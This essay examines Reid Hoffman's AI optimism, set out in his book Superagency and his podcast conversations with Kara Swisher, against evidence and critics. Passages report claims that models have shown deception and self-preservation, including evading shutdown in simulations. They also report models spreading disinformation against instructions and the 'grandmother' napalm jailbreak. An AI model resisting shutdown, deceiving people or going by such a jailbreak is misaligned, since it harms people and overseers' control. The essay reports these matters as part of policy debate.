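# Reid Hoffman's conversations with Kara Swisher on AI optimism and Superagency

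## The conversations and the two speakers

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded LinkedIn and was among the first backers of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Kara Swisher is an American journalist who has covered the technology industry for more than thirty years. Between March 2023 and January 2025, they discussed AI on at least four podcast episodes. Hoffman is optimistic about AI and opposes slowing its development. Swisher likes him but doubts much of what his industry promises.

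Hoffman made his case at greatest length in *Superagency*, a book he wrote with Greg Beato and published in January 2025. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said he wrote it partly because humans are generally bad at transitions, so somebody should describe the good outcomes worth working toward. The title builds on the word agency, which the podcast notes to AI & I's *AGI is coming. Reid Hoffman just wrote the book* define as "the ability to make decisions that affect outcomes". That definition could include companies and software, but Hoffman's argument is about people, so agency is better understood here as a person's ability to make choices and act on them to shape their own life. Superagency is his name for what a society gains when millions of people acquire the same new capability at once.

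Some people who disagree with Hoffman fear existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. They worry mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when Hoffman and Swisher discussed it in March 2023, the month OpenAI released it, but it is now far behind the frontier.

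### Who they are

Hoffman belongs to what Fortune called the "PayPal Mafia" in 2007, a network of people from the payments company PayPal who went on to found or fund a good part of Silicon Valley. Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and David Sacks are also in it. Most of them have since parted from Hoffman politically. He gives heavily to Democrats and has argued about politics with Thiel since they were undergraduates at Stanford. He recalled those arguments in an interview on a San Francisco stage on 7 December 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year*. He forecasts the hurricane for 2027, but he still argued that day against slowing down. He is a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, co-founded the AI company Inflection, and has sat on Microsoft's board since 2017, though GeekWire (2026) reported in June that he would not stand for re-election.

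Hoffman was also the founding host of *Masters of Scale*, a business podcast with an annual summit, and he and Aria Finger host *Possible*, a weekly show about how the future might go well.

Swisher worked for *The Washington Post* before moving to San Francisco as *The Wall Street Journal*'s first dedicated internet reporter, according to American University's *Rubbing Elbows*. She later co-founded the technology news site Recode, helped produce its Code conference and hosted *Sway* for *The New York Times*, according to the Karsh Institute's profile *Kara Swisher*. Her main outlets now are *On with Kara Swisher*, where she interviews one guest at length, and *Pivot*, a news commentary show that she and the entrepreneur Scott Galloway started in 2018. Her memoir *Burn Book* (2024) describes her disillusionment with founders like Mark Zuckerberg and Musk, whom she had once rooted for. In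 a passage quoted in KQED's *Kara Swisher's "Burn Book" Recaps a Career Reporting on the Tech Industry*, she charged that tech companies had become "key players in killing our comity".

Swisher is not opposed to technology. At the University of Texas in October 2024, the month of her second *On* interview with Hoffman, she spoke in favor of self-driving cars and said AI would never replace human creativity. She objected to too few companies having too much power, as Airhart (2024) reported in *Live with Kara Swisher*. Her criticism was sharper a year later, when she told Bob Safian on Masters of Scale (2025) that AI removes friction and that she feared, especially for the young, that "you never have to try and therefore you atrophy in so many ways". She was speaking to Safian rather than Hoffman, though on the network Hoffman helped to start, and her fear is close to the opposite of Hoffman's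 claim about agency.

Exactly when Swisher and Hoffman met is unclear. According to the notes to Vox Media's *Reid Hoffman Talks Trump, Thiel & AI*, the March 2023 episode of *On*, they have known each other since "the 90s, when he was fresh off the sale of PayPal", but eBay bought PayPal in 2002. Whether they met in the 1990s or around 2002, they had known each other for some twenty years when she first interviewed him on *On*.

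In the same episode Swisher told her co-host, Nayeema Raza, that Hoffman was "one of the good ones". Vox Media's summary doesn't include her reasons, but they were most likely political and personal. Hoffman was spending his money to oppose Donald Trump while old friends of his supported Trump, and Swisher had soured on many of the founders she used to admire. If those were her reasons, she was praising his conduct, and could still disagree with his forecasts about AI or think that a handful of companies, including some he has a stake in, have too much power.

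### The recordings, in order

The March 2023 episode of *On* came shortly after Silicon Valley Bank failed, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Hoffman left OpenAI's board. His departure also prompted his interview in Newcomer's *This Kicked Off With a Dinner With Elon Musk Years Ago*. The dinner was about a decade earlier, and Hoffman says Musk told him to get into AI. He and Swisher discussed GPT-4, the pressure on Washington to resolve the bank crisis, his donations to Joe Biden and other Democrats, his strained friendships with Thiel and Musk, and why he was so bullish on AI.

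They shared a stage a year later, when Swisher was touring with *Burn Book*. Simon & Schuster's *Kara Swisher's Burn Book tour* lists Hoffman with her at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco at noon on 7 March 2024, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with her at another San Francisco venue that evening. Her podcast, *On*, ran the Altman event four days later as *How did Kara Scoop OpenAI, and More on Burn Book* (2024), with Altman asking the questions. It seems never to have run the Hoffman conversation, but the Commonwealth Club records many of its events, so it may have a recording.

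On 15 May 2024, Hoffman and Finger hosted Swisher in Possible's *Kara Swisher on AI, media, and accountability* (2024). Going by the show's timed list of topics, only about fifteen of the 58 minutes fall under headings that name AI: its effect on misinformation in the media, its effect on politics, and whether training AI on other people's work is "stealing". The rest covered climate and health technology, the state of the news business, Swisher's book, a possible TikTok ban and how to shape capitalism. The hosts also brought in Pi, the chatbot made by Hoffman's company Inflection, for an aside on Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the *Los Angeles Times*. The episode is mainly evidence of Swisher's views, since only one item on the list is marked as a question for Hoffman, about whether TikTok was worth buying.

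A week later *Possible* reran the first interview, On with Kara Swisher's *Reid Hoffman talks Trump, Thiel & AI* (2023), alongside a short talk by Hoffman on tech journalism. Anyone quoting the interview from the *Possible* feed could mistake it for his view in May 2024, though he gave it fourteen months earlier.

The second *On* interview came out on 28 October 2024, eight days before the presidential election. Swisher had recorded it live at Hoffman's own event, the Masters of Scale Summit in San Francisco, at least a few days earlier, since Purohit (2024) filed a dispatch from the summit, *Inside Silicon Valley's Most Important Conversations*, on 25 October. Vox Media's full title, *Reid Hoffman on Trump, Elon, Peter Thiel and Lina Khan*, fairly reflects the interview's priorities. Khan then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law.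 Vox Media's summary lists AI last, after the election and the business world's response to Trump. It also lists Hoffman's positions at Greylock, Microsoft and Inflection and his early investment in OpenAI, so anyone who read it knew about these interests.

The conversation about *Superagency* is on *Pivot*. People may well look for it on *On* first, but *On* seems to have run no Hoffman interview around the book's launch. *DeepSeek Fallout, Meta Settles with Trump, and Guest Host Reid Hoffman* (2025) appeared on 31 January 2025, within days of the book. Hoffman, Swisher and Galloway discussed the book, why spending money on AI is a good thing, and the hype and fear around DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just rattled American technology shares. Hoffman is in only part of the 72-minute episode. Swisher and Galloway went on without him to cover Meta's $25 million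 settlement with Trump, buyout offers to federal employees and the confirmation hearings of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *Masters of Scale* then released the episode on its own feed as *Reid Hoffman joins Kara Swisher and Scott Galloway*, billing Hoffman as the show's founding host.

No recorded conversation between the two since January 2025 has surfaced, which is a long gap in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Both have kept talking to other people. In June 2026 Hoffman told Rana el Kaliouby on her podcast, *Pioneers of AI*, that Musk's SpaceX "isn't an AI company", a remark that Fortune (2026) reported. That month he also explained his departure from Microsoft's board to the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on *Possible*.

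### Friends, stages and politics

All four conversations have passed through something Hoffman hosts or helped to found. He hosted one, Swisher recorded another at a summit he hosted, and his podcasts reissued the other two. Podcasters often trade episodes, and both sides gain listeners. But it does mean that Hoffman took part willingly and was content enough with the conversations to share them with his own audience.

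Both speakers also had books out, hers in the spring of 2024 and his in January 2025. Podcasting is also a business for Swisher, whose *Pivot* is in effect a joint venture between her, Galloway and Vox Media. *'Podcasts are the NBA'*, an Associated Press profile of Swisher (Sloan, 2026), reports that Galloway expected the show to be a $15 million to $20 million business this year. Swisher calls her work "reported analysis" and is open about having biases. Kelly McBride, an ethics expert at the Poynter Institute, a journalism think tank, told Sloan that shows like Swisher's can come very close to the limit of what she would count as journalism. McBride's test is whether the people behind a podcast have set it up to produce fact-based information.

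Swisher's record with politicians suggests that friendship needn't make her go easy on someone. She is on good terms with Pete Buttigieg, but when he said that nobody had consulted him about whether Joe Biden should run again, she answered, "Sure, but you have eyes." She is also on good terms with Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, and when he filled in for Galloway on *Pivot*, she scolded him for his soft treatment of Steve Bannon. She can probably be as tough with Hoffman, and an old acquaintance can ask about a broken friendship or a political donation in a way that a stranger couldn't.

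The conversations are more likely to fall short in checking claims. A forecast about AI and jobs, or a claim that some past technology turned out well, takes time to test, and a live event or a brisk news show allows little. Politics takes up some of that time. Both *On* episodes have Trump and Thiel in their titles, and Hoffman's quarrels with famous former friends make better listening than a discussion of how to evaluate a model. The conversations are good evidence of what Hoffman believes and how he defends it against a sceptic. But Swisher may have left out some objections because the election took up the time, and an objection she dropped may still be strong.

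### Transcripts

The written record is less complete than the audio. *Possible* posts transcripts of its episodes on its website, so the May 2024 conversation is the easiest to quote with confidence. It is less clear whether the show also posts transcripts when it reruns an episode of someone else's show. Vox Media lists the original *On* episode of March 2023 at 58 minutes, so any shorter reposted copy is missing material. *New York* magazine, which used to distribute *On*, printed condensed versions of some of its interviews. Condensed text is adequate for a speaker's main position but a poor guide to how hard the interviewer pressed, because follow-up questions are likely to be cut.

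The machine transcript of *Pivot* garbles names. Manas AI, the drug-discovery company that Hoffman co-founded, appears as "Manus", the name of an unrelated AI company. The headline of The Next Web's *Reid Hoffman leaves Microsoft's board to go 'founder mode'* had the same error until the site corrected it in a later version (2026). A dropped "not", or a line of Galloway's attributed to Hoffman, would be much harder to spot than a wrong company name, so any wording that an argument depends on needs checking against the recording.

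Episode summaries are even weaker evidence. Publishers write them to attract listeners, and while they are reliable enough on which subjects came up, they seldom give anyone's answers. Publishers also copy summaries from one another, including the errors. When *Possible*, which Hoffman hosts, reran the March 2023 interview, its notes repeated the impossible date for the sale of PayPal, although Hoffman was at the company when eBay bought it.

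## Hoffman's case that AI will widen human agency

Hoffman starts *Superagency* with people's fears. In his view, people who worry about losing a job, being watched or being misled are worried about losing control over their own lives. He told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, that even the fear of Terminator robots is about human agency.

People had much the same worries about earlier technologies. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, Hoffman recalls that critics expected the printing press to spread heresy and blamed the car when men saved up for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 *Time* magazine reported labor experts' warnings that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", yet US unemployment was lower when the book came out than it was in 1961. The choice of year favors Hoffman's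 argument, because the country was just coming out of a recession, but his point still holds because unemployment fell a long way during the 1960s.

The positive half of Hoffman's argument is that a general technology gives each person a new capability, and that each person gains again because other people have it too. *Superagency*, by Hoffman and Beato, uses its title word for both gains. On launch day, in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman on AI 'Superagency'*, Hoffman asked Bob Safian whether he would rather have his X-ray read by a radiologist or by a radiologist with an AI. A patient who never opens a chatbot still benefits from the radiologist's AI. People who dislike AI could therefore gain from it, so Hoffman's case doesn't depend on everyone becoming an enthusiast.

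The historical argument is the weaker half of Hoffman's case. People who feared the printing press were wrong about many things, but that doesn't tell us whether people who fear AI are wrong. Hoffman also acknowledges that nearly a century of religious war followed the press. Some complaints about AI have little to do with agency. A novelist whose books a company used without payment, for example, mostly thinks it unfair. Hoffman can concede some of this because he needs only the claim that widely available tools usually let people do more of what they want. He makes that claim on the condition that billions of people get "equitable, hands-on access".

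### The car and the doctor

On *Pivot*, Hoffman explained superagency using the example of a car. Having a car lets you travel farther, and if your doctor has one too, the doctor can come to you when you are too ill to travel. He had used the same example a day earlier, with a sick grandparent or child as the patient, at the event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025).

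Economists would call the doctor's visit a positive externality, a benefit to you from something another person owns. Cars also have large negative externalities. The World Health Organization's *Global status report on road safety 2023* put road deaths at about 1.19 million a year, more than half of them pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Many of those people died because someone else had a car. Superagency has to mean that the gains from other people's use exceed the harms, but Hoffman's example includes only the gains.

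House calls are also an odd choice. They made up about 40% of American doctors' encounters with patients in 1930 and around 1% by 1980, according to a commonly cited estimate. Once most patients could drive, doctors could stay in their offices with their equipment. That suited people with cars, but a patient without one may have been worse off than before cars were common. Unequal access can therefore take away an option people once had. Hoffman expects something similar at work. He told Safian that a professional without AI will soon look like one who refuses to use a computer, which means many people will adopt it because they have to.

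Hoffman acknowledges that transitions bring losses. Changes in agency are "never only additive", he told Safian, and the driver of a horse carriage loses something when cars arrive. But the loss can last a long time. *Engels' Pause* (Allen, 2009) estimates that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%, so a weaver could easily have died before seeing the gains.

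Hoffman argues that society made cars safer by using them and correcting the faults, which is the model for what he calls iterative deployment. He gives the example of seat belts, which he says the industry resisted until others forced it to accept them. The US government didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the Model T.

### Four attitudes

Hoffman sorts people into four camps. Doomers fear catastrophe and want to stop AI. Gloomers think AI is inevitable but expect mostly bad results, such as heavy job losses. Zoomers want as much AI as possible, as fast as possible. He calls himself a bloomer, meaning he wants to speed up AI while managing the risks. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that the suffering between now and the arrival of a good AI medical assistant "is all on us" for not building it faster. He told Safian that, unlike the zoomers, he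 doesn't think everything will turn out well unless people steer it.

The labels describe Hoffman's position better than his critics' positions. None of them covers someone who believes all the claims about the medical assistant but still wants frontier models to arrive more slowly. Swisher doesn't fit either, since she objects to the industry's power and hasn't called for AI to stop.

### A doctor and a tutor on every phone

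In the March 2023 interview and on *Pivot*, Swisher got Hoffman to give his best examples: a medical assistant on every smartphone for under $5 an hour, a tutor in every subject, and AI for cancer research. He has long used the examples of the assistant and the tutor. In June 2023 he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that both would soon be possible and would matter most to the billions of people without doctors or decent schools.

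Hoffman has been less consistent about whether the medical assistant already exists. On launch day he spoke to Safian as if his phone already had one at least as good as the average doctor. Two days later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he claimed only "line of sight" to it. He added that it wouldn't put general practitioners out of work, because many people can't reach a doctor, especially at 11 p.m. on a Friday.

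The best direct test so far counts against Hoffman's case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned some people to one of three chatbots and left the rest to use whatever they normally would. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the group without them. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The chatbots, GPT-4o among them, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The comparison group could also search the web and knew the National Health Service, so the trial is weak evidence about a village with no clinic. Still, it gives reason to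 doubt that a chatbot's medical knowledge is enough yet to make its users healthier.

AI does better in the hands of professionals, which fits the second half of Hoffman's argument. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an OpenAI-based tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but their patients didn't report significantly better outcomes, and OpenAI helped run the study. The radiologist example has stronger support. In MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and had 44% fewer scans to read (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues,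 2025).

In the Associated Press interview that Fortune carried, Hoffman imagined an AI tutor teaching many subjects and even giving spiritual advice or counseling. Trials so far have been narrower. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school students practiced English with a GPT-4 chatbot for six weeks, with teachers in the room. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. That is a good result for six weeks, and these are the kind of students Hoffman has in mind.

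But the design of the tutor matters a lot. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school math students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on the exam, which they took without the chatbot. A second version, which gave hints written with teachers' help, mostly removed the harm but didn't produce a clear gain on the exam. Swisher's fear that people who never have to try will atrophy looks reasonable for the ordinary chatbot, which is the kind most students have.

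Hoffman's claims about cancer research offer less to test. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founder at Manas AI, the oncologist and author Siddhartha Mukherjee, had gone through every step of drug discovery looking for places where AI could speed up finding and evaluating candidates at least tenfold. He also said the company was very young and had few employees. Tenfold more candidates wouldn't mean tenfold more medicines, because trials in patients still take years and most drugs fail in them.

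### DeepSeek and the price of a better assistant

DeepSeek's model seemed to undercut the case for expensive AI, but Hoffman said on *Pivot* that the company had depended on larger models. He told Goldman that, to the best of his understanding, DeepSeek "required access to ChatGPT" for its training. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he was almost sure it had some kind of access but thought nobody yet knew which kind. In their *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek's Guo and colleagues (2025) later denied deliberately training it on OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledged, however, that the web pages used to train its base model included text written by OpenAI's models.

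He correctly told the Council that DeepSeek's headline cost of about $5 million made sense for a final training run but left out all the experiments before it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million and says that this excludes earlier research.

On *Pivot* he then defended spending $50 billion to $80 billion on data centers. Microsoft, on whose board he sat, had just announced plans to spend about $80 billion in one year. He said, for example, that ten times the chips could be worth buying for an assistant that is only 20% better. This can make sense if enough people share the cost, even though it sounds like a terrible deal.

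Suppose, with invented figures, that the first set of chips costs $5 billion and the larger set costs $50 billion. The extra $45 billion, spread over five years of use, comes to $9 billion a year. Suppose also that the average user values the original assistant at $200 a year, so a 20% improvement is worth $40 a year.

| Users (illustrative) | Extra chip cost per user per year | Worth it at $40? |
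|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $90 | No |
| 225 million | $40 | Break-even |
| 1 billion | $9 | Yes |

This works only if the extra chips go into training a better model, which costs the same however many people use it. If the company needs the chips to answer users' questions, costs rise with use and adding users helps much less. The figures also leave out electricity and staff.

Even where users gain more than the chips cost, the company may not get its money back, since many users pay nothing. If Hoffman is right about DeepSeek, and large models make it easy to train good small ones, a rival can offer most of the improvement without buying most of the chips. That would help superagency but make it even harder for investors in the data center to recover their money.

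### Who gets the gains

Swisher was skeptical, having heard technology companies promise before that everything will cost pennies. Hoffman has the stronger argument on the price of computing. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Ten minutes with an assistant at $5 an hour would cost 83 cents. But advice is only part of the price of medical care, and a patient who learns she needs a scan still has to pay for it.

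She also pointed out that electricity both lights homes and electrocutes people. Hoffman doesn't really disagree. He told Safian that AI gives superpowers to terrorists and criminals too. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he called for regulators to guard against the gravest dangers first and monitor the rest as people use the technology. He and Swisher disagree mostly about how far companies will correct faults that make them money.

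Galloway's objection on *Pivot* concerned who captures the value. The day before, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had raised a similar objection with Hoffman, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that innovation tends to concentrate wealth unless political institutions prevent it. Hoffman replied that concentrated wealth predates industry, and that Apple's chief executive uses the same iPhone as an Uber driver. He also suggested that auditors check what AI companies do and that government have access to the results.

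The iPhone comparison doesn't address unequal ownership, because two people can have the same phone while one owns far more of the company. Access to AI is also less equal than access to the phone, since OpenAI was already selling a $200-a-month version of ChatGPT when Hoffman spoke. His co-author, Beato, seems to share some of the worry. The notes to an interview on Keen On America describe a tension between Hoffman's optimism and Beato's more measured view, especially on whether big technology companies deserve trust and whether AI will help people beyond the privileged.

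Reviews of the book were mixed. One favorable review, also titled *Superagency*, called it pragmatic and grounded in historical precedent. Kirkus Reviews' *Superagency* found the precedents oversimplified and the ideas friendly to industry, and objected to a comparison between regulating language models and outlawing robbery. People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?* more usefully argued that the book says little about how AI might concentrate wealth and power, and that people who let a chatbot think for them may be mistaking convenience for agency.

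Hoffman partly answers the concern about dependence. He told Safian that a passenger in an Uber gives up driving but gains agency, because the passenger chose the ride and can get home after a few drinks. This argument is fair for tasks people can already do or don't care to learn, but it fits the Turkish students badly because they were at school to learn the math.

### Jobs

Hoffman expects AI to take over scripted work such as customer service, and expects many other workers to lose their jobs to people who use AI. In the Safian interview, he advises workers to start using AI themselves, and to use it to learn the new skills or find a different job.

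Good evidence shows that AI can help weaker workers catch up. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. Hoffman would hand these jobs over to AI entirely, so the same technology could raise a novice's output for a while and later replace the novice.

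Effects on employment are harder to pin down. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant change in pay or hours through 2024. Young Americans have fared worse. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier, the same economists had used payroll records for millions of workers to estimate a relative fall of 13%. That earlier study compared workers within the same firms, so a firm-wide slump is an unlikely explanation, but it couldn't rule out other problems specific to fields like software.

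So far this looks less like the mass unemployment warned of in 1961 than like certain careers becoming harder to enter. That is still a problem for Hoffman's advice to become the person using AI, because an experienced programmer can follow it in her current job, but a graduate has to get hired first.

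## His answers to those who want AI slowed down

People who want AI slowed down worry about what companies are building on the way to something like a good medical assistant, and how fast. They don't usually deny that the assistant would help. Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and has known Hoffman for nearly twenty years, put their case to him on *Possible* in late 2025. The transcript is in the center's *FEED DROP*. Raskin also created infinite scroll, which keeps a social media feed from ever ending, and says he learned from it that incentives overpower good intentions.

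Raskin argued that companies are releasing a technology they cannot inspect or control, faster than any technology before it, and that models have already shown deception and self-preservation. The winner could own much of the world economy, so each company has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. He cited *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), an experiment in which language models competed for simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. When Aria Finger, Hoffman's co-host, asked Raskin whether he supported a pause, he said that put it too simply. He wants companies to coordinate and develop AI differently.

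The most prominent recent call to slow down came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds frontier models. On 12 September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. He thinks that even an extra year or two spent on making models do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk (Choe, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*). The next day he told CBS that a strong enough model could evade attempts to shut it down, and that this had already happened in simulations (龙, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, in Chinese). If he is right, a company might be unable to withdraw a model after releasing it.

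In 2023, Hoffman worried mostly about people misusing AI. In June he mentioned hacking, and in December he told Fortune (2023) that he expected "players like the Russians" to interfere in the next year's election. These are serious dangers, but a company can at least try to block a bad user. Raskin and Amodei also worry about a model that causes harm when nobody has asked it to.

### Correcting faults in use

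Hoffman's main answer is iterative deployment, releasing AI in stages and correcting the faults that turn up. In Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), he told Spencer Greenberg that people don't learn to use a technology well by stopping to get everything ready. Greenberg gave an example of a fault that planning would probably miss. A user got ChatGPT to give a recipe for napalm by asking it to play a late grandmother who used to read such recipes aloud at bedtime. Once someone posts a trick like that, the company can work on blocking it.

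This works only if somebody notices the fault, the company wants to fix it, and the damage done in the meantime is bearable. A silly trick that spreads online meets all three conditions. Harm to a lonely user's mental health may not meet even the first. Hoffman told Raskin he wouldn't be surprised if good research found that chatbots had prevented more suicides than they had caused. Raskin replied that only the companies have the data to find out, and that they have a reason not to look because the findings could make them liable. He disclosed that his side had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits over such deaths.

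Hoffman said he agreed "1000%" that companies should have to answer a set of questions about harms, at first perhaps only to the government. This is a bigger concession than he made it sound, because releasing a product in stages won't correct a harm that nobody is measuring. ChatGPT had been public for about three years, and neither speaker could say whether it had prevented more deaths than it had caused.

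He also compared AI to a vaccine that harms five people in a million and saves 5,000. But before the public gets a vaccine, manufacturers normally test it on thousands of volunteers and regulators review the results, which is much closer to what his critics want.

Some releases also can't be reversed. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and remove the safety training. Hoffman accepts this, and in January 2025 he told Goldman that he worried about open models reaching terrorists and rogue states. He therefore already makes an exception to iterative deployment, which raises the question of how many more he should make.

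In the Clearer Thinking interview, he gave another reason to keep going: larger models seemed easier to align with what people want. He called the evidence "a little bit worse than a proof". The argument has some merit, since a more capable model understands requests better and is harder to trick with a made-up story. But the same ability helps a model get around restrictions, and a model that understands what people want won't necessarily do it.

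### Who would obey a pause

In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hoffman didn't sign, and he discussed why later that year in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics*. In October 2025, another group called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Asked about that letter a few weeks later, with Raskin beside him, Hoffman said he thought pause letters were "frankly dumb". He argued that the people who respond to an appeal to humanity slow down, which gives the lead to those who don't care. He didn't think even 80% of developers would slow down at the same time.

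This is a good argument against a voluntary pause by a few careful companies, if the careless ones are close behind and able to carry on. It is weaker against a law, which would bind careless companies too, at least within one country. Such a law would also be easier to enforce than one covering most software, since few companies have the data centers to train a frontier model.

People inside the companies describe the same dilemma but draw a different conclusion. Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel caught because less conscientious people will take over if their companies stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if their companies continue. Hoffman wants the conscientious people to stay in the lead. That makes sense only if they have enough time to be conscientious while leading, which Benton doubted.

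Hoffman's prediction that rivals won't slow down together now looks a little weaker. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, though agreeing is easier than acting. Anthropic had started only one part of Amodei's plan on its own, and the other parts need rival companies and governments to act. Antitrust law also makes competitors nervous about agreeing on a common pace.

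### China

On *Pivot* in January 2025, Hoffman cited DeepSeek as proof that China is a real competitor. He made the same point to Goldman that week, arguing that the United States has to stay ahead. Swisher calls this kind of argument "Xi or me", meaning that Xi Jinping wins unless American technology companies are left alone. Her jibe is fair in that the argument suits any company that wants to avoid regulation, though the argument may still be true.

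Hoffman answered that suspicion directly in the conversation with Raskin. He joked that people always have a "great Satan somewhere" and that China now fills the role. He also said that the race isn't only with China, because some people in American technology wouldn't slow down either. But he insisted that the difference in values is real and not a smokescreen, and gave China's use of AI for mass surveillance as an example.

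The argument depends on China being close enough to overtake the United States during a pause, and the evidence mostly supports Hoffman on this. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones. Amodei would like an extra year or two, but if the United States slowed down that much and China didn't, the United States would probably lose its lead.

However, the argument also holds only if Chinese progress is independent of American progress. Hoffman's belief that DeepSeek relied on ChatGPT is a reason to doubt this, and it makes it hard for him to cite DeepSeek as evidence that China will race ahead alone. If Chinese companies learn from American models, then slower American progress means slower Chinese progress too, though nobody outside those companies knows how large the effect is.

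Raskin raised a more basic objection, that people who talk about beating China picture the prize as a weapon the winner controls, when nobody has yet shown that anyone can control it. If he is right, winning the race would harm either country, so each would have a selfish reason to agree to slow down. Amodei wants to bring governments, including authoritarian ones, into his plan. Hoffman thinks a global moratorium would require a utopian level of cooperation. Governments have made narrower deals with enemies, for example on nuclear testing, but inspectors can detect a nuclear explosion more easily than a training run.

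### Pandemics and other dangers

Hoffman's remaining answer is that AI also protects people from other disasters. According to a summary in Russian state media, Sputnik's *美媒：领英联合创始人呼吁向怀疑者展示人工智能的好处* (2026), he told *The Washington Post* in September 2026 that AI could strengthen cyber defenses and speed up vaccine development, but accepted that people could also use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

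AI's potential to reduce other dangers counts against a pause only if it would reduce them by more than a delay would reduce the danger from AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that over the next century there is a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic, and a 1 in 10 chance of one from AI. Spread evenly, the pandemic risk is about 1 in 3,000 a year. If, very generously, we assume that advanced AI would remove all of it, delaying that AI by a year would add about 0.03 percentage points of risk. If the risk from AI is 10%, the delay is worth it if researchers use the year to bring that down to 9.97%. If the risk is only 0.1%, they would have to eliminate a third of it.

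These figures are guesses, and a bad year for pandemics could be much worse than average. Still, based on them, the argument seems to work only for people who already think AI risk is very small.

Vaccines are also a weaker example than they seem. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorized it eleven months later. Most of those months went into trials and manufacturing, so faster design alone would have saved very little time.

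Hoffman's argument is stronger for ordinary illness. He told Greenberg that every month of delay means more suffering, and Amodei agrees. In the CBS interview, Amodei said that his father had died of hepatitis C when treatment cured about 40% of patients, and that a few years later a new drug cured 95%. He gave this as part of the reason he wants AI's benefits to arrive, and he opposes a complete ban on superintelligence because it would give up medical breakthroughs. Slowing frontier AI development would delay some cures, but companies could keep using existing models for medical research, and work on more specialized systems wouldn't have to stop.

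### The rules he accepts

Hoffman supports some regulation. In May 2023, he told Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* that he expected a rule giving every AI an accountable human owner. He supported almost all of Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. He told Fortune it was a "very good start" and "exactly the kind of approach" governments should take. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

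Hoffman has since praised California's SB 53, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, as an example of policy based on data. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It doesn't require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

He is much less keen on rules that keep people from using a product. He compared Illinois's ban on AI therapy to banning power looms, or banning cars to protect the horse and buggy. He also told Raskin that companies could put a medical assistant on every phone within months if lawmakers got the liability rules right, presumably by making companies less liable. Reducing liability is hard to reconcile with iterative deployment, because the threat of a lawsuit is one of the main reasons a company corrects its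 faults. He is most sympathetic to strict rules for children, because they are still learning to make their own decisions.

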